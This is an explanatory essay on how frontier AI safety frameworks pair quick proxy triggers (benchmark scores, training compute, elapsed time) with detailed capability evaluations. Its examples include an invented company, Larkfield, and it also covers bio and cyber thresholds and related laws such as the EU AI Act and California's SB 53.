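# Fast triggers and detailed evaluations in AI safety frameworks

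## What two-stage testing is and why frameworks use it

Two-stage testing is a method AI developers use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The developer first takes a quick, easy measurement, such as the model's score on an automated test or the amount of computing power used to train it. If the measurement passes a preset value, the developer begins a slower, more accurate evaluation of the model's capabilities, and the result determines which safeguards apply. Several companies have written the method into their safety frameworks, which are public rules that list the capabilities that call for extra protection, the protections, and how the developer will determine whether a model has reached the level of concern.

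The capabilities in question are mostly the ability to help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Strong safeguards may slow innovation and reduce access to useful systems, as Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) concede in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. So developers want the safeguards to depend on what a model can do, rather than protecting every model as if it had all of these capabilities. Finding out what a model can do takes time. The more thorough checks listed in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) include expert red-teaming (specialists trying to draw harmful help out of the model), outside assessments and laboratory studies. This work can occupy scarce specialists for weeks. For Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in autumn 2026, the safety and security report runs to 217 pages, by the count of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini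 4 Argon*.

Models change faster than that. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The *Hindustan Times* article *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that Google had a successor to Argon ready two weeks after making Argon widely available.

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. OpenAI followed with a beta version, and in May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt a framework. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one. METR's *Common Elements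 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to prescribing two stages, since its signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at set trigger points and deepen the assessment according to the results.

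### The chain from proxy to response

The process has five steps: proxy, trigger, detailed evaluation, determination and response. The example that follows uses invented numbers and an invented company, Larkfield, which has just trained a model called L5.

Larkfield's framework sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must respond. For biology, a model reaches the threshold if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so Larkfield uses a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for it. Its proxy is the model's score on 300 automatically graded questions about rescuing failed laboratory procedures, a test that runs overnight. Another developer might use training compute, the months since its last full evaluation, or the model's error in predicting text.

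The trigger is the proxy score at which Larkfield has committed to act. Larkfield set it at 60 percent before training began. L5's predecessor scored 48. If L5 had scored 52, Larkfield would have filed the result and gone ahead with the release. L5 scores 66, so the trigger fires.

The detailed evaluation takes five weeks. Engineers prepare a version of L5 that does not refuse dangerous questions, and virologists spend days working with it. Larkfield also recruits volunteers who know a little biology, gives half of them L5 and the other half only a search engine, and compares how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The difference between the groups, called uplift, is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they already had.

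A committee then makes the determination, or formal decision. It can find that L5 has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence is not enough to rule out that it has. The volunteers with L5 did somewhat better, but the groups were small and the virologists disagree about how much the advice would help in a real laboratory. The committee records that it cannot rule out that L5 has reached the threshold. Larkfield therefore treats L5 as if it had, and adds filters for dangerous biology questions and tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) before releasing L5.

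Real frameworks contain the same steps under different names. The table compares Larkfield's chain with three of them. The Microsoft column is based on the passages that METR reproduces.

| Step | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy | Automated "scalable evaluations" | Model size, origin, general benchmark scores; sometimes light versions of the danger tests | "Leading indicator assessment" |
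| Trigger | A preset "indicative threshold" | A material increase in capability since the last full assessment | The model shows frontier capabilities |
| Detailed evaluation | "Deep dive" | "Critical capability assessment" | "Deeper capability assessment" |
| Determination | A Safety Advisory Group reports its finding; company leadership has the final decision | The model has or has not reached a defined capability level | Low, medium, high or critical risk |
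| Response | Safeguards before release, or already during development at the highest level | Security and deployment protections | Protections; a pause if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce the risk |

The match is not exact. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the quick check mostly to decide which later versions of a model need the full assessment, because the company carries out that assessment before the first general release of any new frontier model. OpenAI runs its automated tests on every model its framework covers and lets its advisory group decide whether to do a deep dive. A score above the indicative threshold informs that decision but does not settle it.

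OpenAI's model Astra went through much of this sequence in 2026. The company first judged that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels. It then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. By then OpenAI was already revising the 2025 text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

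### How the tests can go wrong

A missed detection is a failure to flag a model that is over the threshold. If L5 was dangerous but had scored 52, Larkfield would have released it with no further check. A false alarm is flagging a model that is not over the threshold. If L5 was harmless, Larkfield spent five weeks on a false alarm.

Developers guard against missed detections by setting the trigger to fire before a model reaches the capability threshold. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin. Suppose Larkfield believes that a model capable of giving real help would score about 75 on its questions. Its trigger at 60 then leaves a 15-point margin for errors in that estimate and for progress between tests. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly before its critical levels because a model might otherwise reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A wider margin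 reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

Test results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Poor elicitation causes missed detections at both stages. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test, but its score will be a poor guide to what an attacker could get from it with the refusals removed. OpenAI therefore tests versions that hardly ever refuse, using the best supporting software it has. It still treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because someone may later find a better method.

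This makes it harder to rule out a threshold, meaning to show with adequate confidence that a model is below it, than to show that the model is above it. One convincing demonstration establishes that a model can do something, but a failed attempt establishes only that these testers did not succeed with the tools and time they had. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which METR excerpts, required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results out of the model even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. As models improve, fewer will pass such a test cleanly. Mowshowitz notes that Google does not rule out several thresholds in its summary for Argon.

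### What a trigger can start

In Larkfield's case, the trigger started more testing. It could also have halted release or training, or started provisional safeguards, which apply until the determination. How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on which of these responses the trigger starts.

Of the responses a trigger can start, more testing does the least harm if the trigger is wrong. The developer loses some weeks of specialist time and perhaps releases the model some days late, but users of its existing models notice no change. A developer can therefore reasonably accept a trigger that is wrong more often than right, provided it has the staff to follow up every alarm. If the trigger fires on every model, the specialists won't have time to examine any of them properly.

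Provisional safeguards also affect people outside the company. A filter that blocks dangerous biology will also turn away some students and vaccine researchers, with no safety benefit if the alarm was false. The harm is moderate and ends when the developer formally determines that the model is below the threshold. It is smaller still if the developer prepares the safeguards without switching them on. OpenAI commits to starting this preparation when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination. A developer can tolerate a fair number of false alarms when they trigger provisional safeguards, though fewer than when they trigger only testing.

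A halt immediately leaves computing clusters idle or shifts them to other work, and customers wait while competitors carry on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others advanced without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. After two or three halts over harmless models, managers would also be under heavy pressure to raise the trigger's threshold or abandon the rule. A trigger that stops work by itself therefore needs a much lower rate of false alarms than a quick proxy measurement usually offers.

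This is probably why OpenAI ties its halt to the Critical capability level and not to an automated score. Under the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the protections were ready, the company would put further development or deployment on hold or add measures such as more precise tests.

The coding company Magic went further and let a benchmark score lead to a halt in development. Under its policy, as METR quotes it, if a model scores above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Magic must adopt a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations, and must stop development if those evaluations are not ready in time. Magic can avoid the halt by building the evaluations early, so a false alarm need not do it much harm.

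One argument for halting training on weaker evidence is that some dangers arise before release. A thief could copy the weights, or the model itself could cause harm inside the company. Continuing to train for five weeks while the evaluators work adds to that risk. A pause of a few days, long enough for a second quick test, would disrupt training far less than an open-ended stop, so a developer could accept more false alarms.

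### Why one stage is not enough

A developer that relied on the proxy alone would confuse general ability with danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes this point about training compute in its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A compute limit may exclude smaller models with harmful capabilities and give evaluators too many large models whose abilities are benign. The Forum concludes that compute is at best an initial filter. Larkfield's laboratory questions are closer to the danger than compute is, but they don't measure it directly either. A model may answer them from memory and still be of little use to a novice whose cell culture has died for a reason not found in textbooks.

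Relying on the detailed evaluation alone fails for a different reason. If Larkfield updates its model every two weeks and each evaluation takes five weeks, two newer versions exist before the results on the first are in. The company must then hold back every update or decide case by case which ones to release without an evaluation. It would make those decisions close to a release date, when it is most tempted to call an update minor. A trigger fixed in advance removes some of that discretion. The Forum warns more generally that without thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc.

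The detailed evaluation corrects the trigger's false alarms but not its misses. A harmless model that sets off the trigger is cleared a few weeks later, but a dangerous model that doesn't set it off never gets the detailed evaluation. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, if the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

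Developers have added triggers for fuller testing besides a high score. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check that its automated tests still measure the right things. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, whatever the automated tests showed. By contrast, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that one of its models is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold.

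## Defining the capability threshold

Before Larkfield could choose a trigger, it had to decide what the trigger should detect. It used threat modelling to set its biology threshold, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help people with basic training make a known weapon. In threat modelling, which developers borrowed from cybersecurity and national security, analysts work out who might use a model to cause severe harm, how they would do it, and where the model would improve their chances.

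### From a path to harm to a threshold

Analysts define a capability threshold in four steps: they describe a path to severe harm, find the step where a model's help would matter most, identify the ability the model would need to provide that help, and specify the safeguards that a model with that ability needs. They can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might help someone cause it, or start from something models do well and ask how people might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that good threat modelling usually does both. Analysts then use workshops with specialists, tabletop attack exercises and studies of earlier technologies to narrow the broad concern to a specific attacker with specific tasks.

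Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, considers biological and chemical weapons. He thinks it plausible that someone with the right expertise could produce and release certain weapons on a modest budget, without especially hard-to-get materials. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still want to use it this way. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging pictures and video. Because expert advice is scarce, the worry is that an AI model could advise a novice as effectively as a human expert would. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls such a model a "virtual substitute" for the adviser.

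The path to harm determines which safeguards are needed. If the harm comes through advice, the developer must stop users from extracting the advice and stop thieves from taking the weights, since a thief could remove the model's refusals. The path also depends on conditions outside the model. Karnofsky notes that effective restrictions on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might reduce the risk without any change to the AI.

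Only some dangerous abilities need a threshold. OpenAI tracks a category only if it can identify a plausible causal path to severe harm and measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with existing tools (for example, those available in 2021), and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Karnofsky adds that the safeguards must be expensive or slow to prepare. Otherwise, the developer can apply them as soon as the risk looks plausible.

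### How much risk is too much

A threat model describes how harm could happen, but not how likely it is. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm that a company or society will accept. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold describes only what the model can do, while the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

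*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk is what the public cares about, and it allows comparison between dangers. A company that sets its biology and cyber thresholds separately may unknowingly accept far more expected harm from one than from the other. Fixing the risk limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to declare an estimate acceptable after seeing it. But estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base release decisions on, and evaluators can measure capabilities with much less uncertainty.

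Under this procedure, the company decides how much risk it will tolerate and identifies how a model's capabilities could lead to harm. It then sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed that limit without safeguards.

Some invented numbers show why this is difficult. Suppose Larkfield will tolerate adding a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills thousands. If it expects ten serious attempts a year by people using its model, the model can raise each attempt's chance of success by at most about one in 10,000. If it expects one attempt, the limit is one in 1,000, and if it expects a hundred, the limit is one in 100,000. Larkfield has no good count of such attempts, so the limit could vary a hundredfold depending on its guess. No trial could detect increases that small anyway. With 300 volunteers, Larkfield could reliably detect a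 rise in success from 10 to 25 percent on a harmless laboratory task, but it would then have to judge what that rise meant for a real attack.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why the probabilities are hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst events are rare. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

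Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to choose the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Britain's limits for transporting dangerous substances are 100,000 times looser than Switzerland's limits for fixed installations and tunnels.

For these reasons Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. This seems right. The approach still requires guesswork, but moves it to a time when no release is waiting and outsiders can examine the assumptions. However, the threshold can go out of date if attackers multiply or defences improve.

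Developers have only partly defined how much risk they will tolerate. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but its definition doesn't include a tolerable probability. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. Paying too little attention to likelihood can make a threshold too strict.

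### Anthropic's threshold for known weapons

Anthropic sets its threshold for non-novel weapons at AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The terms in this definition range from easily testable to barely testable.

A trial like Larkfield's can measure uplift, but someone still has to decide how much uplift is enough to "significantly help." The threshold also doesn't specify a baseline. The model will look more dangerous if the comparison group has only a search engine than if it has last year's best chatbot. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this ambiguity by using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's separate threshold on novel weapons gives the best models of 2023 as an example baseline.

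Anthropic's threshold refers to **"individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds"** and gives undergraduate degrees in science or engineering as an example. Evaluators can recruit people with such degrees, but Anthropic doesn't specify the group's size, budget or time limit. Six graduates working for a year will get further than one working for a fortnight, so the result depends partly on how the trial is designed. Karnofsky defines the same threshold somewhat more tightly, specifying a college education with a moderate amount of time and money, and asking whether the attacker would have a substantial chance of success.

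**"Create/obtain and deploy"** covers everything from acquiring the weapon to releasing it. Evaluators can't run the whole sequence, so they test parts of it with harmless substitutes and then estimate how the parts combine. If a novice with the model has an even chance of completing each of four independent stages, the chance of completing all four is about 6 percent. A committee could defend calling that either significant help or very little.

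**"Chemical and/or biological weapons."** Help with either kind satisfies this part of the definition, so a developer that tests only biology could miss a model that is dangerous in chemistry. OpenAI covers both in one category but prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It uses the results as indicators for the whole category.

Experts have to decide which weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", because no test of a model can settle this. Anthropic says it uses the word "catastrophic" in its plain meaning. If the experts count only agents that could start a pandemic, fewer models will reach the threshold than if they also count a poison that could kill several hundred people in one place.

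Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own safeguards at this level include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls for the weights.

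### OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyberattacks

A model at OpenAI's High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, which in cybersecurity mainly means more attacks of the kinds that already happen. A model at the Critical level creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, such as a single attacker breaking into military or industrial systems.

OpenAI defines a model as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" and describes two ways a model could do so. It gives two criteria for Critical, either of which is enough. One concerns zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

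| Level and route | What a test can measure | What needs judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Whether the model completes every stage of an attack on a practice network without help | How strong the defences must be, and whether the practice network resembles a real one |
| High: automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | How many flaws the model finds and exploits | Which flaws would be useful in a real attack |
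| Critical: zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Whether each exploit works, whether the flaw was already public, and whether a person helped | How many systems are "many", which are "hardened" or "critical", and what "all severity levels" requires |
| Critical: novel attack strategies against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal" | Whether the model reaches the goal from one general instruction | Whether the strategy is new, and whether the target was hardened |

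The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects to the word "automating", because a model might make human hackers far more productive before it could replace them. OpenAI could reply that the words "including by" make the two routes to High examples, so a model that removes bottlenecks in some other way could also qualify. Evaluators would then have to rely on the general phrase about removing bottlenecks, which no test measures directly.

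In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. The rise is large, but neither score establishes that a model has removed a bottleneck for real attackers, whose targets may have no easily exploited flaw and may have staff watching for intruders. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High capability threshold.

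The decision on Astra also relied partly on judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert assessments alongside evaluation results as reasons for not ruling out the Critical level. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra met the threshold, it described this as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The wording in the formal definition is "without human intervention", which is stricter if read literally. A public summary needn't repeat every condition, but the difference would matter to an auditor trying to reproduce the decision.

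At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, the 2025 text also requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Whether development stops could therefore depend on what counts as "many" systems.

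### Tripwires and the hardest tests

Karnofsky uses "tripwire capability" to mean a capability that should set off strong safeguards. Despite the name, this is a capability threshold, not a quick trigger. He proposes six, covering weapons, hacking, persuasion and AI research, but says they are a sketch that deeper analysis may overturn.

He complains that companies' descriptions of thresholds are too open to interpretation, and that their tests are much easier than the tasks that would pose a real danger. If a model fails an easy test, that is reassuring under almost any reading of the threshold, but if it passes, the result is neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger. He therefore pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant evaluation that someone could in principle run within a year or so.

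For basic weapons production, the limit eval would be a trial like Larkfield's, with laboratory tasks similar to the hardest parts of the work. For cyberattacks, hackers as skilled as those in a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part, and would have to match what the best programmes have achieved. Karnofsky cites as a precedent the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

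A model that does well on a limit eval might still lack the tripwire capability, because success under controlled conditions doesn't guarantee success outside them. But no practical test remains that could show the model lacks it, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly.

Designers of cheaper tests can also use the limit eval to choose what to test. They look for a task that a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval, so failing that task is evidence that the model would fail the limit eval too. Larkfield's 300 questions about failed laboratory procedures would work this way only if a model that can't answer them also can't coach a novice through the real work. That assumption could be wrong, since a model might do badly on written questions but identify the problem at once from a photograph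 of the novice's equipment. Larkfield would need to run both tests on at least a few models to check the assumption.

### Two thresholds in sequence

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two thresholds that developers apply in sequence. An enabling capability threshold identifies an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. Meta's example is doctoral-level proficiency in biology. Once a model crosses this threshold, the developer uses an acceptable development or deployment threshold to decide whether the model, with its safeguards in place, is safe enough to train further or release.

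Larkfield could not rule out that L5 had crossed the enabling threshold. It must next decide whether L5 is acceptable with filters and tighter security. The answer depends on how Larkfield plans to release the model, because a filter on its own servers does nothing once anyone can download the weights.

Both questions need a baseline. A developer can use a fixed baseline, comparing every model with the world at one date, or a moving baseline, measuring how much each model adds to what is already available. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". Suppose Larkfield treats a 10-point rise in volunteers' success as significant and compares each model with the best one already on the market. Five releases in a row could each add 4 points without crossing the threshold, even though together they would raise volunteers' success by 20 points.

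A fixed baseline prevents this, but a careful company may then hold back a model while competitors sell equivalents with weaker protections. According to the Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including models with downloadable weights. A fixed baseline seems better for the capability threshold because it keeps successive measurements comparable. The developer can still consider competitors' models when deciding how to respond to the result.

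### Precise or broad wording

Larkfield could make its threshold precise by defining it as the point at which volunteers using the model complete 80 percent of a 12-step laboratory exercise within two weeks. An auditor could repeat the trial and get a clear answer. But a model that helped only with the one step where most amateurs give up might raise the average score by just one step out of 12, while removing the main obstacle to making a weapon.

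A precise threshold can also give warning too late. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is an AI-driven advance equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the acceleration has been under way for months by the time it is met. Outsiders may also be unable to check a numerical measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that third parties can't verify OpenAI's figures for perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), which the company has proposed as a basis for shared limits.

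A broadly worded threshold covers more of the possible dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them much easier for newcomers. This description also covers a model that makes hackers more productive without automating anything. But evaluators can't test for the risk until they have chosen a specific ability to measure, and a developer that chooses after seeing the results can pick an interpretation that puts the model below the threshold.

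Developers can also use that freedom to be cautious. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A threshold tied to a score on existing models would not have allowed that decision.

The best arrangement is probably to keep the broad threshold and publish in advance a precise test result that is sufficient, but not necessary, for crossing it. For example, Larkfield might commit to treating a model as over the threshold if at least twice as many volunteers finish the exercise with it as with a search engine. If the result falls short, the committee must still consider the virologists' evidence and can find that the model is over the threshold. An auditor can check whether Larkfield obeyed the numerical rule, and Larkfield can't use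 a vague phrase to escape it. Managers would still be tempted to set the number too high, so outside experts should review it and the reasons for it before the first model is tested.

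## Training compute and elapsed time as triggers

Larkfield's proxy was a test score, which it could get only once it had a model to test. Two other proxies, training compute and elapsed time, are available sooner because neither requires asking the model questions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and elapsed time is the time since the developer's last full evaluation.

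A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to choose the model's size and the amount of data before reserving the machines. The estimate takes minutes. A compute figure also means much the same thing at every company, whereas two companies' biology tests may have nothing in common. That makes compute convenient for legislators, who have to write one rule for all developers.

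### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these active parameters.

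Suppose L5 has 400 billion active parameters and Larkfield trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. L5 would have crossed the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and needed about 42 trillion to reach California's. One real model of this size is the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta reported in 2024 that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

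An outsider can instead make a rough estimate of training compute from the hardware. If Larkfield had 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and got 40 percent of that speed in practice, training L5 would take about 104 days. A regulator who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could reverse this calculation to estimate the total compute.

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a set of problems, and the developer trains it on the results. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six more. Generating and training on ten trillion tokens would add 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations to L5's total, nearly doubling it. The European and Californian rules both count this later training, so a developer that stops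 counting after the main run could cross a compute threshold without noticing.

### What crossing a legal line starts

| Law | Compute line | Further condition | What crossing it starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | A presumption of systemic risk, notification within two weeks, and duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
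| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | A published safety framework, a public report with each new model, and incident reports, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |

The European rule comes closest to a two-stage test, because crossing the threshold leads to an evaluation. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties still apply if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its benchmark results or number of users, so a dangerous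 small model can still come under the rules if someone notices it. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

In California, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so a developer can't rebut it. The law applies as soon as a developer begins training a model it intends to train past the threshold. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but doesn't prescribe any particular evaluation. Every three months by default, large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's legislature passed a rather different bill in June 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law.

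With 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, Larkfield would have to notify the EU about L5 but would have no obligations to California or New York. Neither the EU threshold nor the states' threshold marks a known level of danger. The states' 10²⁶ threshold comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which his successor revoked, and it was above the compute of any model known at the time. A federal law could also preempt the state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz doubts that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was better than no bill, given how much state law it would have preempted.

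### Effective compute

Once a developer's models routinely exceed a fixed compute threshold, the threshold no longer helps it decide which models need a new evaluation. Some developers therefore decided to evaluate again when a new model's compute reached a set multiple of that used for the last model they had tested.

A trigger set as a multiple of raw compute would not account for improvements in training methods. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) instead used effective compute, which it defined as roughly the compute a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. Suppose Larkfield trains L5 with twice the compute of its predecessor, and better methods make each operation 2.5 times as productive. L5's effective compute is then five times its predecessor's.

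To measure the 2.5, Larkfield would train several smaller models by its old methods and plot their error in predicting text (which perplexity also measures) against the compute each used. It would then extend the curve to L5's error to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed. This estimate is very sensitive to small measurement mistakes. If error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a fourfold increase in effective compute reduces the error by only 7 percent, so a 1 percent mistake in measuring L5's error would change the estimated multiple by about 20 percent.

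In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic planned to measure performance on material relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, so a model that had improved mainly at writing poetry would score little higher. Anthropic called the choice of method an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric.

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic undertook to test models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Otherwise, a large run might have gone far past a threshold before anyone tested the model. Anthropic acknowledged the drawback that a half-trained model may do worse on the tests because it has not yet had all its fine-tuning.

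Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in compute. Google estimated that this corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. This fits the formula, because if a developer enlarges the model and the training data by the same factor, a sixfold increase in compute multiplies each by the square root of six, or about 2.4. L5, with five times the compute of its predecessor, would have set off Anthropic's trigger but not Google's.

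Anthropic's 2025 policy also used effective compute to restrict training. If a model fell just short of a capability threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training on any other model that reached the same effective compute.

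### Adding a clock

After training, engineers can improve a model by finding better prompts, connecting it to new tools, or writing software that lets it work through a long task in steps. These changes can make the model much more useful to an attacker without altering its weights. Both companies therefore added a time limit, originally three months. Anthropic extended its limit to six months in October 2024 because its evaluators had been rushing to meet the shorter one. It used calendar time because it had no metric for these improvements.

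The 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model met either condition. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one at any time. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary. Anthropic hoped to finish each assessment, including the decision, within about a month of the trigger.

The company compared each new model with the last one it had comprehensively assessed, which matters if a developer releases many small updates. Suppose Larkfield fully evaluates a model and then issues four updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor. A fourfold trigger would never fire if Larkfield compared each update only with the one before, but it would fire at the fourth update if Larkfield used the fully evaluated model as the baseline, because that update has about five times the model's effective compute.

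A time-based trigger needs no measurement, and a developer can't delay it by choosing a convenient benchmark. But it fires on the same day whether progress has been slow or fast. An example in Anthropic's current policy shows how large the difference can be. If compute and efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold in a year and threefold in six months. At double that rate of progress, it grows 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. In the slower case, the six-month trigger would fire first, because effective compute would take more than seven months to grow fourfold. In the faster case, the fourfold trigger would fire first, in less than four months. Keeping both triggers makes a developer less vulnerable to changes in the pace of progress.

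Such a change may already have happened. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### What replaced the multiples

Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a new release doesn't automatically lead to another. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier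 reports.

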